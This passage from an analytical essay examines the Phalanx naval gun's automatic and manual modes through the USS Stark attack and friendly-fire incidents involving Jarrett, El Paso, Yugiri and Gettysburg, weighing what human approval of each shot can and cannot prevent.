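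A Navy review recommended courts-martial for Brindel and Moncrief. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Attack on Stark Ends 2 Careers*, Admiral Frank Kelso, commander of the Atlantic Fleet, chose non-judicial punishment instead and gave each man a letter of reprimand. Both accepted accountability for the ship's lack of readiness. Brindel retired at the lower rank of commander, which cost him about $100,000 in expected retirement pay, and Moncrief resigned, giving up any pension. Kelso explained that the attack had come from an unexpected source, that both officers had behaved heroically in saving the ship, and that trials would prolong the families' grief. The executive officer received a lesser letter of admonition.

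In the Los Angeles Times' *Probe Didn't Go 'High Enough'*, Brindel says he was disappointed that the Navy had blamed him without scrutinising his superiors. Summers had also blamed people higher up, for sending a small force into the Gulf without air cover. When Admiral Carlisle Trost, the Navy's top officer, endorsed Sharp's report, he wrote that the larger questions about the chain of command were being examined separately.

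The Navy changed the rules of engagement after the attack. The Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) records that the revision clarified a captain's authority to act on hostile intent, which suggests Sharp's superiors found the old rules less clear than he did. The 1988 report concerns the opposite error, in which the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner they had mistaken for an attacking fighter.

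### Would automatic mode have saved the ship?

Summers wrote that the Phalanx was "by all accounts" capable of destroying the missiles. He was probably right on timing alone. The gun's search radar gives up to 69 seconds' warning of a 600 mph missile. The official account in June put the two hits 25 seconds apart, so the second missile was about 3.6 nautical miles behind the first. If the gun had opened fire on each at 1 nautical mile, it would have had about 18 seconds between the first missile's arrival and the start of the next burst. The version in service at the time carried about 20 seconds' worth of ammunition, which was enough for both missiles because each would have been within that distance for only seven seconds.

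The missiles' direction is a bigger problem. Stark was heading 300 degrees and the missiles came from about 270, roughly 30 degrees to the left of the bow. On frigates of this class the Phalanx is on the hangar roof near the stern, and the superstructure blocks its view forward. The Naval Institute's article puts the missiles' path near the limit of the gun's arc of fire and possibly along the edge of its blind zone. If they were inside the blind zone, the gun could not have fired at them in any mode.

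The crew could have given the gun a clear view of the missiles by turning the ship. A 60-degree turn to the right would have put the missiles directly off the ship's left side, and a smaller turn might have been enough. Stark instead held the same course from 20:58 until after the second hit. Automatic mode does not steer the ship, so the crew would have had to make the turn even if the gun had been set to automatic.

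The gun also had a loose wire and was overdue for calibration. An error in measuring the barrels' elevation could have sent the rounds too high or too low. The computer's automatic aim correction might have made up for a small, steady error, but an intermittent one would have been harder to correct. The Navy's earlier tests aboard the Stoddard are therefore weak evidence of how a gun in this condition would have performed.

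Stopping only one missile would have helped less than it might seem. The first missile did not explode, but investigators judged it the more damaging of the two because it carried burning propellant further into the ship. Each missile brought in about 300 pounds of propellant. The Naval Institute's article attributes the deaths to the second missile, but investigators found three men who appeared to have been killed by the heat or flame of the first.

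The blacked-out passages leave the question partly open. They include several findings directly after those on the gun's maintenance, and most of the recommendations. The few recommendations still legible include medals for the crew and a claim against Iraq for the damage. If Sharp's team judged whether a working Phalanx could have hit the missiles, that judgement is not in the released copy. On the public evidence, automatic mode would have given Stark a real chance, and a much better one if the ship had also turned, but nothing in the record supports the claim that it would have saved the ship.

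Manual mode might have worked almost as well as automatic. "Authoritative sources" told the Los Angeles Times that even in manual the gun's radar should have sounded an alarm early enough for the crew to fire. A warning of up to 69 seconds would also have left time to arm the chaff launchers, which took a sailor about 45 seconds that night. A rule requiring human approval for each shot would forbid automatic mode but allow manual, so Stark could have followed such a rule and still had most of the protection it lost by leaving the gun in standby.

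Automatic mode does have the advantage of needing nobody at the panel, and the Phalanx operator had been away for almost 20 minutes when the missiles hit. In manual mode, someone else would have had to notice the alarm and approve the shot, in a room where people were sending radio warnings and trying to find the captain. A gun already in automatic could have fired without them. But someone would still have had to choose that setting earlier in the evening, and this watch had not armed the chaff launchers or loaded the machine guns.

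The loose wire was a fault in the machine, although people had known of the test failures and sailed anyway. The obstructed view was a limit of the design, and turning the ship would have cleared it. Everything else that kept the Phalanx from firing was a decision or an omission by the crew. In standby the system was not ready to engage anything, so its computer neither missed the missiles nor misjudged them.

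Three days before the attack on Stark, an Iraqi Mirage approached the destroyer USS Coontz. When the jet came within 39 miles, the crew asked the pilot to identify himself, turned the ship broadside, put an anti-aircraft missile on the launcher and armed the chaff. The pilot never turned towards the ship, so the encounter did not test whether these steps would have stopped an Exocet. But they would have dealt with the two weaknesses that mattered most on Stark, its heading and its lack of readiness, without automatic fire.

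### USS Gravely and later combat

The Phalanx's clearest success in combat came in January 2024, when it shot down a Houthi missile close to USS Gravely. In *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (Ziezulewicz, 2024), a senior defence official confirmed the shot but declined to explain why the ship had used its last line of defence when it carried much longer-range missiles. The official did not disclose which mode the gun was in.

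Gravely's Phalanx could have been in either automatic or manual mode. Against a subsonic missile, a few seconds are enough for an operator who is already watching the panel and expects to shoot. Gravely's crew had good reason to expect an attack, because the Houthis had been firing missiles and drones at ships in the area since the previous October, while Stark's crew did not believe an attack was coming. Comparing the two ships cannot show how much automatic mode adds, because nobody outside the Navy knows whether Gravely used it.

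American destroyers fought off many more missiles in 2026, during the war with Iran. USS Spruance destroyed 12 drones and four anti-ship cruise missiles on its deployment (Bahtic, 2026, *US Navy destroyer downs 12 drones, 4 missiles in Middle East*). USS Frank E. Petersen Jr. warded off scores of Iranian missiles and drones (Hlad, 2026, *After 40 days of combat, Navy destroyer returns home*). These totals don't show which weapons hit the targets. Destroyers try to hit incoming missiles far from the ship, so the Phalanx may have played little part. To measure what automatic mode contributes, the Navy would have to publish which weapon made each kill, what mode it was in, and how long the crew had to respond.

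## USS Jarrett and other cases of fire at the wrong target

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, the Phalanx on the frigate USS Jarrett was in automatic mode when it fired at chaff from the battleship USS Missouri, and several rounds hit the battleship. There were no casualties. The incident is the clearest known case of a Phalanx selecting the wrong target in a war zone, and the operator's power to break off an attack did not prevent it. The gun's accidents in exercises had other causes. In a more recent case, people who approved every shot also fired at their own side.

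### The burst at Missouri's chaff

The official account is a short passage in the Department of Defense's *TAB H -- Friendly-fire Incidents*, part of a study of depleted uranium in the Gulf War. Three American warships and the British destroyer HMS Gloucester were shelling Iraqi-occupied Faylaka Island when Iraqi forces on shore launched a Silkworm anti-ship missile. Gloucester shot it down. During the engagement the battleship Missouri launched chaff, and the Phalanx on Jarrett, which was two to three miles off Missouri's port side, "malfunctioned and fired a quick burst at the chaff".

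Missouri's executive officer estimated that four rounds struck the ship. They had lost most of their energy, and all but one bounced off, leaving dents. The other went through thin metal, crossed a guest berth and probably fell into the sea. The low energy is consistent with the distance, since Missouri was at least twice as far away as the gun's maximum effective range. The gun was therefore probably aiming at something closer, with the battleship behind it in the line of fire.

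The evidence for this account is thin. The Department of Defense lists two sources for it, a Pentagon news release of 13 August 1991 and an interview with the executive officer in January 1998, nearly seven years after the event. That officer had been on the ship that was hit, not on Jarrett. The department was investigating who might have inhaled uranium dust, so it had little reason to examine why the gun fired. Stars and Stripes (1991), the newspaper for US forces, printed a list of friendly-fire incidents three days after the release. Its entry for Jarrett describes the ship firing at "a chaff rocket" and does not mention a malfunction.

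### Morning or afternoon

The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri's Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* puts the burst several hours later, during a false alarm. In this version, Iraqi forces fired two Silkworms at 4:52 a.m. One soon fell into the sea, and Gloucester shot down the other. Missouri's crew switched the ship's four Phalanxes from standby to automatic, but the guns did not fire, and Jarrett's gun was too far from the missile to engage it.

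By the afternoon Gloucester had left and the destroyer HMS Exeter was with the group. When Iraqi troops dynamited an oil well, Exeter's crew saw the smoke and warned the other ships that a missile was probably on its way. Missouri launched chaff, which came down between the two American ships. Jarrett's Phalanx was already in automatic mode and fired at the chaff.

A video from the compartment that controlled Missouri's main guns shows the crew bracing for a missile and later putting on gas masks, in what the article describes as a separate alarm. The video is evidence of a second alarm, but it doesn't show that Jarrett fired during it. The War Zone links to a blog post, not a naval record, for the second incident.

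Naval histories do not settle the matter because they omit the burst. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Jarrett (FFG-33)* describes the morning attack in detail, including the missile's speed of 605 knots and Jarrett's launch of chaff, but does not mention the Phalanx. The command's daily timeline, *Appendix H*, summarises events up to 6 a.m. on each date, so it would list a burst in the morning attack under 25 February and one in the afternoon under 26 February. It lists neither, although its compilers warn that it is incomplete. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Last Battleship Sailor*, based on the story of Missouri's captain, mentions the Silkworm and Gloucester but not Jarrett's rounds.

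These histories show that the official timing is possible. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *USS Missouri under Attack by Iraqi Silkworm*, chaff and flares confused the missile's guidance that morning. A Navy summary of the war, published by the Department of Defense, reports that the first Silkworm landed between Missouri and Jarrett, so the frigate was in the area.

But the official account may be wrong about the place. Rear Admiral Sam Cox, the Navy's director of history, writes in *H059.1 Desert Storm Part 2 (February 1991)* that Missouri shelled Faylaka on 23 February and supported a feint against the Kuwaiti coast on the 25th. Someone who confused the two bombardments when recalling them years later could also have merged two missile alarms. The War Zone's version is more specific and fits the video, which makes the afternoon slightly more likely, but the evidence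 is too weak for confidence. The ship's operations report for 1991, which the Navy has put online on the page *Jarrett (FFG-33) I* (2020), may give the hour.

The time of the incident affects how one judges the decision to use automatic mode. In the morning a real missile was in the air, and having the gun ready was worth a few stray rounds. In the afternoon people mistook smoke for a launch, Missouri's crew responded with chaff, and Jarrett's gun fired at the chaff. Jarrett's crew would also have had hours since the real attack to reconsider the setting, though they had some reason to leave it alone. An Iraqi battery had fired at the group that morning, and according to Stars and Stripes, a missile had come down near Jarrett the day before, though investigators suspected it was American.

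### What "malfunctioned" could mean

If the gun malfunctioned, a faulty radar or computer treated the chaff as a threat when a working one would have ignored it. The Department of Defense reports a malfunction but does not identify the fault, introducing it only with the words "For some reason". The gun may instead have worked normally and fired because the chaff met its criteria for a fast, approaching object that could hit the ship.

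A chaff rocket could plausibly pass these tests. If Missouri launched one towards Jarrett, the rocket would have been approaching the frigate, possibly at a speed within the set limits. The tests are better at preventing a gun from firing at its own ship's chaff, because a rocket moving away from the gun fails the first test.

Once the strips in a chaff cloud have spread out, they drift with the wind, so a minimum speed high enough to exclude a slow helicopter should exclude them too. If Jarrett's gun fired at a cloud, as The War Zone reports, then either someone had set the minimum speed very low or the gun had a fault. Of the three accounts, only the Stars and Stripes entry specifies a rocket, and it most easily explains the burst without a fault.

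A fault calls for better maintenance and testing, and gives the operator the clear job of watching for behaviour the designers did not intend. If the gun was working as designed, repairs would not help, because it would fire at the next chaff rocket too. The Navy would have to change the gun's targeting criteria, keep ships further apart, or have crews warn each other before launching chaff so that neighbours could take their guns out of automatic. The burst would also be harder to excuse as bad luck, because engineers who knew the criteria could have predicted that a neighbour's chaff might meet them.

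### Stopping a short burst

When a subsonic missile comes over the horizon, a crew has about a minute between the first radar contact and the gun opening fire. Jarrett's crew had much less time to recognise the chaff as a false target, because it came from a ship two to three miles away, already inside the distance at which the tracking radar normally takes over.

The override could have done little once the gun was firing. If an operator had taken two seconds to notice the mistake and press the button, the gun would have fired about 100 rounds at its original rate, which may be more than the whole burst. The crew also could not have waited to see where the rounds went. Even without air resistance, a round would take nearly three seconds to travel two miles, so the first hit on Missouri may have come after the gun had stopped.

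It is unclear what ended the burst. An operator may have stopped it, or the computer may have done so automatically if the rocket slowed abruptly as it broke open and the computer registered that as a kill.

In manual mode, an operator puzzled by a recommendation to shoot in Missouri's direction could have prevented the burst by doing nothing. Four years earlier, according to the Los Angeles Times, Stark's captain had said he kept his gun in manual partly so that it would not fire on other ships. Jarrett's burst shows that his worry was reasonable. But if the target were a missile, the same hesitation could lose the ship, because the gun would not fire.

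The incident therefore partly supports the critics' claim that supervision of such guns is in name only. An override can rarely stop a short burst at a target that has just appeared, but requiring approval before the gun fires does guard against wrong shots.

### Accidents in exercises

In the 1983 accident on USS Antrim, the gun engaged and hit the right target, a drone, but the debris killed a civilian instructor. An operator with unlimited time to check the target would still have approved the shot. Exercise planners can prevent such deaths by flying drones on courses that will not carry their wreckage into the ship, but a crew under attack cannot choose the course of an incoming weapon.

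The computer's target selection played a larger part in an accident in October 1989 (accounts disagree on the day), when the amphibious cargo ship USS El Paso fired its Phalanx at a drone. The gun hit the drone, then engaged it again as it fell towards the sea. Rounds struck the amphibious assault ship USS Iwo Jima and killed an officer. A falling drone can still be moving fast towards the ship, so it can pass the target tests a second time. As the barrels follow it down, they point closer to the horizon, where the rounds can hit other ships.

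The El Paso incident resembles Jarrett's more than Antrim's, because on both El Paso and Jarrett the gun fired at something harmless and its rounds hit a friendly ship. An operator on El Paso who saw the first hit would have known that the drone was finished, but would have had to act before the gun fired again. Keeping Iwo Jima out of the line of fire would have been safer, and the planners could have arranged that before the exercise.

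On 4 June 1996 the Japanese destroyer Yugiri shot down an American A-6E Intruder that was towing a target for its gunners, about 1,500 miles west of Hawaii. According to The War Zone's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane*, the crew were supposed to identify the jet as it came over, then find and fire on the target behind it. They locked on to the jet instead. Both airmen ejected and survived, and a boat from Yugiri picked them up. The shootdown was first blamed on a mechanical failure in the Phalanx, but the cause turned out to be human error, because an officer had ordered the gun to fire before the jet was out of range.

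The jet and the target were on the same course at the same speed, so the Phalanx's tests could not distinguish them. Only the timing of the order could keep the jet safe. American officials said the target trailed about 2.5 miles behind, a gap of roughly 25 seconds at the jet's 340 knots. A Japanese defence official said the cable was only 100 metres long, which is about half a second. The officer would have had time to let the jet pass with the longer cable, but the shorter one made the exercise dangerous however carefully the officer timed the order, because the gun would have been firing almost at the jet's tail.

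The Yugiri incident is also a reason to be cautious about saying that Jarrett's gun "malfunctioned." People first blamed the machine in the Yugiri incident too, then changed their minds when they learned more. No comparable finding about Jarrett's gun has become public.

The usual accounts of these three accidents do not include the gun's mode, so the accidents are weak evidence about automatic mode. The El Paso and Yugiri cases are more useful for showing which harmless objects the gun can engage.

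### When a person decides to fire

The cruiser USS Gettysburg made a worse mistake than Jarrett, even though its captain made the decision to shoot. Shortly before 2 a.m. on 22 December 2024, in the Red Sea, it fired missiles at two US Navy F/A-18 Super Hornets that were returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman. The crew had mistaken the first jet for a Houthi anti-ship missile. The jet's two airmen ejected before it was hit. The second jet's pilot accelerated, and the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind.

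The Navy released its investigation in December 2025. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* sets out the findings:

- Gettysburg had equipment for identifying friendly aircraft, which the Phalanx lacks, but it failed intermittently, and the sailors on watch did not know it was failing that night.
- The data link that shared the positions of friendly aircraft had also been dropping out, and the crew had reduced the main radar's coverage while a helicopter landed.
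- The ship had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier's group and had no part in planning that day's air strikes.
- People called for a ceasefire, but the crew ignored the calls or did not hear them.

The investigators blamed the captain, whose decision to fire they called "neither responsible nor prudent". They also found that action at several levels could have prevented the incident. The Navy discovered that the fault in the identification system affected ships across the fleet and has spent more than $55 million correcting this and other problems in the ships' combat software.

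The most important detail for the argument over the Phalanx is that the watch on Gettysburg did not know its identification system was failing. A person's approval protects a friendly aircraft only if that person has information the machine lacks. An operator on Jarrett probably would have had it, because the crew knew where Missouri was. Requiring a human decision did not save the jet in the Gettysburg case because the captain relied on failing equipment and a team that could not correct its errors.

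Machines supplied much of the bad information in the Gettysburg case, so it is not a fair test of people against machines. The ship also used long-range missiles, so the case does not show how the same crew would have managed a Phalanx. But it is far from the only case in which people had time to look and still fired at the wrong target. In January 1991, according to the Department of Defense, two American A-10 attack aircraft made four strafing passes at a Marine convoy inside Saudi Arabia, under clear noon skies. In 1992 the carrier USS Saratoga fired missiles at a Turkish destroyer, killing its captain and four of the crew. The Independent put this down to a likely mixture of human error and bad luck.

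### Too few cases for a rate

These cases do not show whether automatic mode is more dangerous than manual. To compare them, navies would have to count the hours their guns spend in each mode and how often they fire at the wrong target in each, and no such count is public. A small number of accidents could mean that automatic mode is safe, or only that captains seldom use it near friendly ships and aircraft.

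Even with a good count of hours in automatic mode, the accident rate would be very uncertain because there have been so few accidents. Suppose a navy had recorded one wrong shot in 10,000 hours. The obvious estimate is one per 10,000 hours, but the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about one in 1,800 hours to one in 400,000. A large fleet would have to expect regular accidents at the highest rate in that range, but might go years without one at the lowest.

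The Jarrett incident shows that a Phalanx in automatic mode can fire at things other than missiles and aircraft, whether the cause was a fault or the design. Requiring a human decision for each shot does not always keep friendly aircraft safe either, as the Gettysburg incident shows. These two cases are not enough to estimate how often such incidents happen.

The list of known accidents is probably also incomplete. The Los Angeles Times' *‘Friendly Fire’ Toll in Gulf Is Raised to 35 Americans* reported that the Pentagon first counted six cases of American friendly fire in the Gulf War, then raised the figure to 28, with 35 dead, after investigators tested for chemical traces of American munitions. Most of those cases involved casualties or damaged vehicles. A Phalanx that fires at chaff over empty water leaves no damage to trace, and Jarrett's burst became public only because a battleship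 was behind the target.

Successful supervision is even harder to count, because when an operator breaks off a wrong engagement in time, or declines a bad recommendation in manual mode, there is no accident to list. There may have been many such cases or almost none. Navies could find out by logging every cancelled engagement and checking afterwards what the target was.
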